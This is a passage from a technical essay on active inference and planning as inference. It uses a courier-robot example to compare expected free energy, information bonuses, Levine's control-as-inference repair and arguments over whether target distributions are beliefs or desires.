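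That is a large sacrifice for this owner. The owner's target gives lateness a probability of 0.2 and loss a probability of 0.1, so their log probabilities also differ by $\log 2$. The robot would be indifferent between a certainty of delivering the parcel late without looking at the card and a certainty of losing it after looking. If there were two cards, the robot would prefer losing the parcel and seeing both to delivering it late and seeing neither.

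A designer can avoid this by leaving the card out of the robot's model, since the bonus covers only the hidden states that the model contains. A sharper target also helps, because it makes information worth less utility. One bit is worth 0.36 in utility at the owner's temperature but only 0.007 when $b$ is 100. The temperature is part of the goal, as it was with the matching rule, but here it determines how much utility the robot will give up for information rather than for variety.

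### Agents that plan fixed sequences

The bonus can make an agent sacrifice parcels for trivial information. One reason to include it anyway is that many active inference agents plan in a way that would otherwise make them undervalue useful information.

The best plan for the two gates is to phone and then go wherever the recipient says. But standard active inference agents compare fixed sequences of actions, such as "phone, then north gate" and "phone, then south gate". Each sequence succeeds half the time, the same as going straight to a gate. If phoning carries any penalty, the robot never phones.

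The bonus adds 0.69 to the score of any sequence that includes the call. (The robot would also learn the recipient's location from what happens to the parcel, but this adds the same amount to every sequence, because the standard formula scores each step as if the agent had learned nothing from earlier observations.) The robot therefore phones, hears "south", makes a new plan and delivers on time. The bonus compensates for the planner's failure to account for this change of plan.

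Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, generalized this argument. Wei compared an ideal planner, which takes future learning into account, with one that ignores it while planning but still updates its beliefs as it acts. At any step, the advantage of taking the next observation into account is at most the largest total reward available multiplied by $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the expected information gain. This limit is about 1.18 in utility for both the gates and the card. The actual advantage is 0.5 for the gates and zero for the card, so information gain limits an observation's value but doesn't determine it.

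Wei's main theorem gives an upper bound on how much reward each kind of fixed-sequence planner loses compared with the ideal one. The bound is lower for planners with the information bonus, but this doesn't prove that they earn more, because a planner can do much better than its bound. The theorem assumes that the target is strong enough to keep the bonus from distracting the agent, and that every step has an expected information gain of at least 2 nats. Few agents learn that much at every step, since the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 0.69 nats and learning which of seven possibilities is true provides less than 2. The argument about the gates is a better reason for the bonus than the theorem.

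A more direct solution is to improve the planner. In "sophisticated inference", which Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent considers what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would do then. The utility part of the score now includes the full value of the phone call, but the agent still adds the bonus, so a robot using this method would still pay to see the card. Wei points out that adding the bonus can make the agent collect too much information.

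Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, asked when active inference agents choose the actions that maximise reward. They assumed that the agent already knows the rewards and how its actions affect the world. Their criterion was Bellman optimality, which requires the agent to do as well as possible from every state at every time. When the agent has to infer the state, the standard active inference scheme can meet this criterion if it plans one step ahead, but not if it plans further. Sophisticated inference can meet it over any finite number of steps.

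The gates example shows why the number of steps matters. If only the delivery remains, a fixed sequence is a single action, so there is nothing to revise. If a phone call comes first, the best second action depends on the answer, and no fixed sequence can express that dependence. The target matters too. When states are fully visible, Da Costa and colleagues obtain the best fixed sequence by putting all the target probability on the paths with the highest reward, which is the limiting case as the target becomes sharper.

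### Whether the bonus follows from first principles

Designers of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, often add an exploration bonus by hand. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active inference* that curiosity instead arises naturally in an agent that minimises free energy.

Variational free energy, the free energy of an observation that has already happened, is a standard quantity in approximate Bayesian inference. It is never less than the surprise of the observation, and equals it when the inference is exact. According to active inference, agents interpret what they observe by minimising this quantity. The usual argument is that they should also act to minimise it in the future, and since they don't know what they will observe, they should minimise its expected value.

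Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, showed that this argument leads to a different formula. If $p(o,s)$ is the target extended to hidden states, the natural extension of free energy to the future is

$$F_{\text{future}}=\sum_{o,s}q(o,s)\big[\log q(s|o)-\log p(o,s)\big]$$

whereas expected free energy is

$$G=\sum_{o,s}q(o,s)\big[\log q(s)-\log p(o,s)\big]$$

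The formula for expected free energy differs from the one for free energy in the future only in using the agent's beliefs before the observation, $q(s)$, instead of its beliefs after it, $q(s|o)$. This subtracts exactly the expected information gain. The information bonus therefore comes from the choice of formula and doesn't follow from minimising free energy in the future.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that $F_{\text{future}}$ actively discourages exploration, because it penalises changes of belief. But if inference is exact and the target is defined over observations, we can write $p(o,s)=p(o)\,q(s|o)$. The penalty then cancels and leaves $-\sum_o q(o)\log p(o)$, so minimising $F_{\text{future}}$ amounts to following the log-score rule. A robot that follows this rule would phone if its planner could foresee the benefit, and would neither seek out nor avoid the card.

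*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that a free energy of the future should, like the original, bound how surprising observations will be, and argues that expected free energy does not. For example, looking at the card lowers the robot's expected free energy by 0.69 but doesn't make its deliveries any closer to what the owner wants.

Millidge and colleagues propose starting from the divergence between the predicted future and the desired one instead. Under the same assumptions, this divergence is just the risk term, so the matching rule returns and the robot again loses parcels on a noisy road. Sajid and colleagues describe the proposal as expected free energy without ambiguity. They keep the ambiguity term because they want to model curious agents. That is a reasonable choice for studying curiosity, but it does not derive the term.

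Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition of expected free energy that had a rigorous justification and yielded the four versions in common use. They found that neither of the two main candidates does both. Risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four versions if the target and the forecast agree on how likely each observation is in each state, but nobody has given a rigorous justification for it. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a justification that starts by assuming the agent will reach its preferred states, but it yields only two versions, neither of which has an information bonus.

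There are at least two attempts to fill the gap. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can minimise expected free energy by ordinary variational inference if its model includes extra "epistemic priors". One favours plans that lead to a wide range of states, and another favours states that produce predictable observations. This lets the agent use the same algorithm for perception and planning, and stop at any time with a usable answer. But de Vries and colleagues choose the priors so that the result is expected free energy. Their theorem shows how to compute the bonus, and an agent without those priors wouldn't have it.

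*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* starts from physics instead. Da Costa and colleagues assume that an agent is "precise", meaning that the complete history of its environment determines what it observes and does. They argue that this holds for people because we are large enough to obey classical mechanics. They derive from this assumption that an agent is more likely to take courses of action with lower expected free energy. Their risk term covers states of the environment, so the form with the information bonus is again only a bound. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy the assumption.

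Even if they do, the courier's owner can't use this derivation to decide what to build. Its "preferences" are an interpretation of how the whole system tends to behave. That may be useful to a biologist studying an existing animal, but the owner starts with a goal and wants to know which actions serve it. For the owner, the bonus is justified only if it improves deliveries.

### Experiments in small worlds

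Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri's grid-world experiment, described earlier, shows how the risk term can mislead an agent that is still learning. Their agents had 200 five-step episodes to learn to cross a grid of nine squares. They could see where they were, so there was no ambiguity, but they didn't know what their moves did and received a bonus for finding out. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves led to the goal.

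Agents without intermediate targets improved at first, then got much worse around episode 50 before recovering. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* traces such failures to action sequences the agents had rarely tried. The agents didn't know where those sequences led, so their forecasts were spread over many squares. A spread-out forecast has a smaller divergence from a sharp target than a confident forecast of the wrong square does.

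A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the target gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar sequence that reaches the goal on the fourth move spends three steps on wrong squares, at a risk of 4.61 each, and one step on the goal, at 0.08, for a total of 13.9. A sequence whose forecast is uniform over all nine squares has a risk of 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total. The agent therefore prefers the sequence it knows nothing about to one that it knows will succeed. The entropy bonus in the risk term causes this preference. Under the log-score rule, which has no such bonus, the totals would be 13.9 and 16.4, and the agent would choose the familiar sequence.

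Intermediate targets fix this by making each square on one path the preferred one at the step when the agent should reach it, which lowers the successful sequence's total to 0.33. But agents with these targets learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without them eventually found all six routes, which could help if one were blocked. Their overall scores, 15% for soft targets and 14.2% for hard ones, appear to be the share of all time steps spent at the goal. The maximum would be 20%, since an agent can arrive only on the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind, the gap between the two scores is weak evidence that soft targets are better.

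Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem. The agent crosses a three-by-three frozen lake to find a frisbee, which is in one of two squares, with a hole in the other. Finding the frisbee scores 100. In one condition the frisbee stayed in place, and in the other it swapped places with the hole five times over 500 episodes. The average scores come from 200 runs:

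| Agent | Frisbee stays | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each square by trial and error. The Bayesian agent also tracks how uncertain it is about the moves and rewards. When the frisbee stayed in place, the Bayesian agent and the active inference agent did equally well. When it moved, the active inference agent recovered after one episode, while the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap.

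The information bonus probably doesn't explain why the active inference agent did better. Sajid and colleagues had given that agent a model with two possible layouts, so it could infer from a single fall into the hole that the layout had changed. The Bayesian agent had no such model and needed enough new experience to outweigh all its earlier experience. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that it might have done as well with a richer model. The information bonus was also small compared with the preference for the frisbee. Learning the layout was worth at most 0.69 nats, whereas the target distribution made the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole, a difference of 8 nats.

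The agent with no preferences shows more clearly what the bonus does alone. It fell into the hole about as often as it found the frisbee, because either result reveals the layout. Sajid and colleagues also tested the agents with the frisbee in a fixed place and with matching rewards and preferences. The Bayesian and active inference agents then behaved almost identically, scoring 99.7 and 99.5 when only the frisbee counted.

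To test the bonus itself, an experimenter has to remove it and leave everything else the same. Sajid and colleagues report that Cullen and colleagues did this in 2018 with agents playing the video game Doom, and that the agents with the bonus did better. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues cite studies in which active inference often, but not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning, with marked improvements in environments that keep changing. As in FrozenLake, such an advantage can come from the agent's model of the world, so it isn't by itself evidence for one way of writing the goal over another.

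## Planning as inference and the danger of wishful forecasts

Active inference treats choosing an action as an inference problem. A simpler way to do this is to suppose that the goal has been achieved and work out which actions probably led to it. This approach, called planning as inference, lets a planner use algorithms statisticians developed for reasoning from evidence, but applied literally, it makes the planner choose actions as if it could count on good luck.

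### Success as evidence

In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) gave each action a prior probability and computed its probability given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint compares this to processing sensor data. A robot normally infers the state of the world from its observations, and it can use the same methods to infer its actions from its goal.

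Suppose the courier robot's only goal is punctual delivery, and it starts with equal probabilities for its two routes. By Bayes' rule, the shortcut's probability given a punctual delivery is 0.65/(0.6 + 0.65) = 0.52. The shortcut is therefore the more probable route, and it is the right choice for this all-or-nothing goal.

A graded goal also needs a rule that connects utility to the probability of success. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) made the two proportional. Each route's probability of success then equals its expected utility, as it did with the uncertain threshold.

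Toussaint and Storkey extended this to tasks with many steps. They objected that Attias had to fix the length of the task in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not have the highest expected reward. In their version, the task's end time is uncertain, with later endings less probable. They proved that maximising the probability of success is then equivalent to maximising expected reward with later rewards discounted. In a maze of 10,000 squares where a fifth of moves went astray, their method found the same policy as two standard planning methods in every state the agent had a significant chance of visiting.

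### Averaging the exponential

The version that now dominates discussion uses an exponential instead. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an "optimality variable" $O$ to the agent's model, which is 1 if things went well and 0 otherwise. For a complete outcome $x$,

$$P(O=1\mid x)=e^{b\,u(x)}$$

A probability can't be more than one, so we first subtract the highest utility from all of them, which doesn't affect any ranking. If $q(x)$ is the forecast for action $a$, then

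$$P(O=1\mid a)=\sum_x q(x)\,e^{b\,u(x)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is proportional to this sum times the action's prior probability. If all actions have equal priors, exact conditioning therefore ranks them by the expected exponential of utility, not by expected utility.

Suppose one action gives a utility of 1 for certain and another gives an even chance of 1.8 or 0. The expected utilities are 1 and 0.9, so an expected utility maximiser takes the sure thing. With $b=1$, the expected exponentials are $e^1=2.72$ for the sure thing and $0.5e^{1.8}+0.5=3.52$ for the gamble. Conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 56%. The exponential curve gets steeper as utility rises, so a chance of a very good result raises the average more than an equal chance of an equally bad one lowers it.

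The courier makes the same mistake. When the owner's $b$ is $\log 7$, exponentiating the utilities of the three outcomes gives 7, 2 and 1. These values average 4.90 for the main road and 4.95 for the shortcut, so conditioning narrowly favours the shortcut, although its expected utility is lower. Dividing the averages by 10, the sum of the three values, gives expected target probabilities of 0.490 and 0.495. The rankings can differ because exact conditioning averages $p$ rather than $\log p$, the quantity averaged by the log-score rule.

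Sharpening the target by raising $b$ makes this worse under exact conditioning, even though it brought the robot closer to maximising expected utility under the matching rule. As $b$ grows, the planner becomes more reckless, until only the best possible result of each action matters, however improbable it is. A small $b$ brings the ranking close to that of expected utility. In the gamble example, the planner prefers the sure thing only if $b$ is below about 0.25.

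### Assuming good luck

Learning that a trip went well tells us something about the robot's choice of route, but also something about its luck. Conditioning on success therefore changes the forecast for each route as well:

| Outcome on the shortcut | Forecast | Forecast given success |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 65% | 92% |
| Late | 5% | 2% |
| Lost | 30% | 6% |

The last column correctly describes the trips that count as successes, but it is a bad prediction of what will happen if the robot takes the shortcut. Similarly, the gamble's chance of paying off rises from 50% to 86%.

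A standard identity shows how this affects the ranking of actions:

$$\log\sum_x q(x)e^{b\,u(x)}=\max_r\Big[b\sum_x r(x)u(x)-D_{KL}(r\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Here $r$ can be any distribution over outcomes. The planner scores an action as if it could replace the true odds $q$ with better odds $r$, and subtracts a penalty equal to the divergence between them. For the gamble, the best $r$ gives the good result a probability of 86%, which raises expected utility from 0.9 to 1.54. Subtracting the penalty of 0.28 leaves a score of 1.26, higher than the sure thing's score of 1.

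Levine also describes the error as assuming that the agent has some control over how the world responds to its actions. In a long task, the planner makes this assumption at every step, so one very good possibility can outweigh several likely and terrible ones. Levine warns that the resulting policies can be disastrous.

The repair is to hold the world's dynamics fixed. The planner still looks for the distribution closest to the one it would get by conditioning on success, but it may change only the probabilities $\pi(a)$ of its own actions. For a single choice, it then maximises

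$$b\sum_a \pi(a)\,EU(a)+H(\pi)$$

and the solution is $\pi(a)\propto e^{b\,EU(a)}$. The average over luck now comes before the exponential. At $b=1$ the planner takes the sure thing 52% of the time, and at $b=100$ it takes it almost always. The courier likewise goes back to favouring the main road. It still gets an entropy bonus, but only for varying its own actions. It gets nothing for the road's randomness, because the distribution it tries to match already includes the road's true odds.

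Levine finds the repair slightly unsatisfying because it departs from plain conditioning. The repair is a form of approximate inference, in which the planner matches the conditioned distribution as closely as its actual control over events allows. If every action has a certain result, the planner cannot assume good luck, so exact conditioning does no harm.

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) proposes a different repair, inferring a complete policy instead of a course of events. Each policy's weight is the exponential of its expected return, so the average over luck is again taken before the exponential. For a single choice, this gives the same probabilities as Levine's repair.

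The two repairs differ when the same choice can come up again. In one of Tolpin's examples, the first action earns 1 and ends the task. The second earns nothing and has an even chance of ending the task or returning the agent to the same choice. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.73 under Tolpin's method and 0.55 under Levine's repair. An agent that gets an entropy bonus for each choice benefits from having to choose again, whereas Tolpin's method draws a policy that commits the agent to one action. In Tolpin's grid worlds, an agent trained with the entropy bonus used movements towards the walls to make its behaviour more random.

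### Which calculation is planning?

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations. One finds the single most probable combination of actions and chance outcomes. For the courier, that is taking the shortcut and delivering on time, and the calculation ignores the 30% of parcels that go missing there.

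Another calculation averages over chance outcomes but chooses a fixed sequence of actions. Like some active inference agents, it therefore can't plan to phone the recipient and then go to whichever gate the recipient names.

A third planner averages over the agent's later actions as well, as if the agent would choose them at random, so it underestimates plans that depend on choosing well later. Suppose the robot can turn left to a junction with ten exits, only one of which leads to the recipient, or turn right onto a road that gets there 20% of the time. If the robot knows the correct exit, it should turn left. But this planner gives the left turn only a 10% chance of success, so it selects the right turn.

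Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that planning is a separate type of inference. The planner averages over the possible results of each action and picks the best action at each decision. If every action has only one possible result, this gives the same answer as the first two calculations. Otherwise it can do better, because the agent can choose later actions based on what has happened.

In tests on 5,000 small random problems, an approximate version of this method beat the other types of inference when the results of actions were very uncertain, but exact versions of the first two calculations did better when there was little uncertainty. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make its environment require fewer responses. The new method gave up nothing and earned a reward of 1, while a planner based on fixed sequences gave up reward to make its task more predictable and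 earned 0.33.

Choosing the right type of inference doesn't remove the optimism about luck. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also score plans by an expected exponential, with a risk parameter that has the same effect as $b$. Their planner seeks risk whenever this parameter is positive and maximises expected reward only in the limit as it approaches zero.

The pessimism about later choices can also affect a model that learns from recorded behaviour. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski, 2025) studies models that predict a sequence one item at a time and act as agents when conditioned on a goal. It proves that retraining these models on their own actions makes their policies less incoherent and improves their returns.

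Retraining could help at the junction. Suppose the original data contain equal numbers of left and right turns and a random choice of exits. Conditioned on success, the robot turns left only a third of the time, but when it does, it always takes the correct exit. After the robot is retrained on this behaviour and conditioned on success again, it expects to take the correct exit and turns left 71% of the time. Another round raises this to 93%.

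### Where the goal enters the model

Control as inference adds an optimality variable to the agent's model of the world, whereas active inference usually puts the goal inside the model itself, as a prior under which the agent expects to observe what it wants. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, identify this as the main difference between the two approaches.

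With an optimality variable, the robot keeps its original forecast. If the owner asks how many parcels to insure on the shortcut, the robot can leave the variable out and answer 30%. It gets 6% only when it conditions on success.

With a biased prior, the robot may no longer have its original forecast. In the simplest version, it multiplies each outcome's forecast probability by its target probability and rescales the products. This gives the same 92%, 2% and 6% as conditioning on success. But the robot now uses these numbers as its beliefs about the future, so an owner who relied on them would buy far too little insurance.

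According to Millidge and colleagues, the biased model loses a degree of freedom because one distribution must represent both what the agent expects and what it wants. They also find that the biased prior produces exploration through the information bonus in expected free energy, while the optimality variable produces it only through random variation in the agent's actions. The biased prior is therefore useful, but a designer could instead add an information bonus directly to an accurate model.

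Active inference can plan without distorting the forecast. Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, compared two versions. In the standard version, preferences affect only which plans the agent considers probable. In their new version, preferences are part of the model of future observations, so beliefs about the future, but not the past, shift towards preferred outcomes. The new version also penalises plans that need a lot of distortion, so it favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes without it.

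Parr and Friston tested both versions in a simulated maze with a reward in one of two arms. A cue elsewhere showed which arm was more likely to hold the reward. Both agents went to the cue first and then to the reward. But at the start, the standard agent expected to stay at the cue, while the agent with the biased model expected to end up in one of the arms.

The optimistic forecast was more accurate here because the agent's final position depended on its own later choice, and its preferences were good evidence about what it would choose. But the robot's wish to deliver a parcel is no evidence about the number of thieves on the shortcut. Biased beliefs can therefore improve a forecast of the agent's own actions while worsening a forecast of the world.

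### Optimistic beliefs as a method or an aim

In the exchange about active inference described earlier, Christiano distinguished two procedures that people could describe as minimising prediction error. In the first, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts all its beliefs to be consistent, and then does what it believes it will do. He considered this equivalent to forming accurate beliefs and acting on one's preferences, with the optimism being only an implementation detail.

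With exact conditioning, this equivalence fails when luck matters, as the courier's choice of the shortcut shows. Christiano later proposed weighting each sequence of actions by the exponential of its expected utility. This averages over luck first, as Levine and Tolpin do, so the most probable sequence is the one with the highest expected utility.

In the second procedure, the agent plans its actions to make its future prediction errors small. It might read a textbook so that it can predict more, or lock itself in a dark room where there is little to predict. Christiano thought Friston intended this procedure, and doubted that it describes how people act. He also warned that evidence for the first procedure isn't evidence for the second.

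The effect of the second procedure depends on which predictions the agent measures its errors against. With a fixed target, minimising expected surprise is the same as following the log-score rule, and a courier will stay out of the dark room because no parcels are delivered there. If the agent instead uses its forecasts of what will actually happen, it has a reason to choose whatever is easy to predict, and a courier could score very well by staying in the dark room.

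### Can an agent keep prediction and planning apart?

People can also mix goals into their forecasts, and an online essay from March 2026 argues that this damages both the forecasts and the pursuit of the goals. Someone who can't bear a possible outcome may refuse to think about it, or decide that it is improbable, and so fail to prepare for it. The essay recommends forecasting without favouring any outcome, applying preferences only to the present choice, and trusting one's future self with later choices. Levine's repair similarly lets preferences change actions but not the probabilities of how the world responds to them. The essay relies mostly on its author's observations of people, so the evidence that people often have this problem is weaker than the evidence from the formal examples that the problem exists.

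The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has also argued that prediction and planning are very different kinds of mental work. One participant replied that this is true for an agent with few hypotheses and possible actions, but not for an agent with too many options to consider one by one. For example, someone writing a blog post might have to decide who it is for and whether to include a certain idea. To choose the audience, the writer has to predict whether the post will include the idea, but that is also the writer's choice and may depend on the audience. Another participant added that a more intelligent agent still has this problem, because its own choices are also harder to predict.

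In a small problem, an agent can work backwards. It finds the best last action for every situation, predicts that it will take that action, and then chooses the action before that. The robot at the junction can do this, and its preferences then affect its forecast of which exit it will take but not its forecast of the traffic. A writer can't work backwards through every possible blog post, so they have to guess some of their later choices and revise the guesses as they go.

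Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if believed. Suppose a programmer could build an ambitious version of a project or a modest one. If they expect to build the ambitious version, they will start by redesigning the foundations, and will then probably finish it. If they expect to build the modest version, they will patch the existing code, and the project will stay modest. Accuracy therefore can't settle which forecast to believe, so the programmer has to decide which version they want.

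## Whether a target distribution is a belief or a desire

The programmer can choose between forecasts because believing either one would make it come true. Most forecasts have to follow the evidence instead, so we can tell a belief from a goal by whether it should change when the evidence does. Suppose the depot confirms that a parcel is lost. The courier robot should then believe it is lost, but its owner still wants parcels to arrive on time, so the target of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 should not change.

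A target that changed with the evidence would be useless. Suppose the robot's forecast for the main road rests on ten past deliveries: six on time, three late and one lost. Then five more parcels are lost. With six losses in fifteen deliveries, the robot should now expect to lose 40% of its parcels there. The forecast's divergence from the owner's target rises from 0.03 to 0.33, so the road looks much worse. If the robot instead treats the target as another belief resting on ten records, and adds the five losses to those too, the target becomes 0.47 on time, 0.13 late and 0.40 lost. The divergence then falls to 0.02, which makes the road look slightly better than it did before the five losses.

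Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in the shop, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record because we revise it to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because we try to make the world fit it.

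The two lists could contain the same words, just as a forecast and a target could contain the same probabilities. We can tell a forecast from a target only by knowing what the agent does when the probabilities don't match the world.

### Predictions that never give way

Some proponents of active inference hold that goals are beliefs. They start from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors, either by changing a prediction or by acting to make it come true.

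Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), raised direction of fit as a problem for this theory. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, explained that the usual solution is a "fixed prior", a term he finds unfortunate. For example, evolution fixes the brain's prediction of body temperature, so a person who gets cold can't learn to expect the cold and has to warm up. People also learn beliefs that work like goals. Someone who believes they wear a sweater in cold weather will pick one up on the way out.

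Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". They treat direction of fit as a matter of degree that depends on precision, the confidence the brain places in a prediction relative to incoming evidence. A starving person keeps predicting normal blood sugar and looks for food. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths but finds she isn't may lower her expectations, which turns something like a goal into something like a belief.

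Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the senses indicate 35°C. If both have the same precision, the brain's best estimate is the average, 36°C. If the prediction has 99 times the precision, the estimate is 36.98°C. The prediction barely changes, so the agent can remove the error only by warming up. But the agent also estimates that its temperature is almost normal when it is dangerously cold.

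Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object to the predictive account because a prediction weighted heavily enough to work as a desire can't also work as a belief. Giving more weight (precision) to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. On that account, you reach for a mug by falsely predicting that your hand is already holding it, and you have to discount the signals from your arm until the prediction comes true. But people monitor their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it, so they need to represent both where the hand is and where they want it to be. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain might not separate beliefs from desires, but argue that this can't be true of every level. They also point to addicts who feel compelled to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy.

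Colin Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) argued that attempts to explain motivation by predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out a later version of his argument. Suppose you drink because you predict that you drink water when you are thirsty. This prediction must resist evidence, or a long walk without water would teach you that you don't drink when thirsty. But if you learn that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. You could build in an exception for contaminated water, but you would also need one for every other situation in which drinking is a bad idea. An agent with separate desires can start to prefer bottled drinks without changing its other beliefs.

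Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the brain also learns when to revise a prediction and when to act to make it come true. This may be right, but the brain still needs something like a desire. To learn when to act, it needs some standard for which changes in the world are worth making, and the frequency of past events doesn't provide one.

A different reply is that active inference already separates beliefs from desires. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, distinguish models of movement from models of decision-making. The movement models have no separate term for desires, but the decision-making models, which score plans by expected free energy, contain terms that function as desires.

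Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at what the decision-making models store. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, table B gives the effects of actions, and table C gives the target. Standard learning rules revise A and B after new observations but leave C unchanged. An agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue learns to expect blue and still prefers red, so C passes the test for a goal.

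Much of the dispute is therefore about what "belief" means. In Bayesian statistics, a belief can be any probability distribution, whether or not it follows the evidence. In that sense a target distribution is a belief by definition, so calling it one does not explain how the agent uses it.

Storing the target in its own table isn't enough if the agent learns it in the same way as everything else. Junker and colleagues discuss 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and others in which agents learned their preferences by counting what they observed. Agents that met obstacles more often than the goal came to prefer obstacles, much as the robot with the updated target came to approve of losing parcels. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it is their favourite food.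 People also learn what they like by trying things, but they notice whether food tastes good, so one bite can be enough.

Friston has published work supporting both positions. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, state that active inference explicitly separates beliefs about hidden states from preferences over observations. Others still try to do without the distinction between belief and desire. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, explain desires through "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the distinction unnecessary and analyses desire as inference about feelings and about how much confidence to place in plans. These may be good theories of how brains produce desires, but an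 engineer who writes a target for a robot still has to keep it separate from the robot's forecasts.

### The dark room

An agent that only wants its predictions to come true has a reason to shut itself in a dark room, as Christiano noted. Since most animals don't do this, critics of predictive processing argue that animals must want something besides accurate predictions.

Friston, Thornton and Clark, in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), discuss the problem in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, who speaks for Friston, says that a dark room minimises $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensory signals, but that animals minimise $H(s|m)$, their average surprise given a model $m$ of what they expect to sense. An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find the dark room very surprising.

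This average surprise is the cross-entropy between what happens and what the model predicts. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness a probability of 0.1. In the dark room, the entropy of its signals is zero, but its average surprise is 2.30. In a meadow that is light 90% of the time, the entropy and average surprise are both 0.33. The animal therefore leaves the room. A cave animal with the opposite expectations would stay, and the physicist points out that such animals exist.

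This answers the objection only if the model doesn't learn from the dark room. Suppose the animal's expectations come from ten remembered hours, nine light and one dark. After 90 hours in the room, it remembers 91 dark hours out of 100. Its average surprise in the dark has fallen to 0.09, and going back into the light would now give it a surprise of 2.41. An animal that kept learning this way would stay in the room.

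So the expectation of light must stay fixed while the animal's other expectations change. A fixed distribution that an agent uses to judge where to go is a target distribution, and the animal is following the log-score rule. Friston therefore solves the dark room problem by giving the animal a target, and in doing so he concedes most of what the critics wanted. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) are more open about this in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*. They credit the solution to expected free energy, in which prior preferences make long stays in the dark unexpected for a human, though perhaps not for a bat.

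The information theorist in the dialogue worries that the reply can explain anything. In one example, four camera robots at a football match all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of their view, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper image, another does nothing, and a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. If every behaviour minimises surprise under some model, we learn nothing from being told that an agent minimises surprise unless we also know the model.

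The physicist answers that evolution specifies the target distribution, because animals with unsuitable models die out. He accepts that this is partly a tautology, like saying that the animals that survive are the fit ones. The philosopher replies that many species live in the same wood, so the environment can't determine a single best model. This is a good argument against deriving goals from the environment alone. Evolution may still explain how each species got its target, but the courier's owner has to write its target.

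### When choices can't separate belief from value

So far we could look inside the agent to see which distribution it revises. Someone who sees only the agent's preferences has less to go on. Jeffrey's decision theory, as described earlier, averages desirabilities $V$ using the agent's probabilities $P$. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when an agent's preferences between propositions fit some such pair of functions. Many different pairs can fit the same preferences. If $P$ and $V$ fit, so do

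$$P'(X)=P(X)\,\big(c\,V(X)+d\big),\qquad V'(X)=\frac{a\,V(X)+b}{c\,V(X)+d}$$

provided that the four constants meet three conditions (this $b$ has nothing to do with the sharpness of a target):

- $ad-bc>0$, which keeps better propositions ahead of worse ones.
- $c\,V(X)+d>0$ for every proposition $X$ that has a positive probability, which keeps the new probabilities positive.
- $c\,V(\top)+d=1$, where $\top$ is a proposition that is certain to be true, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

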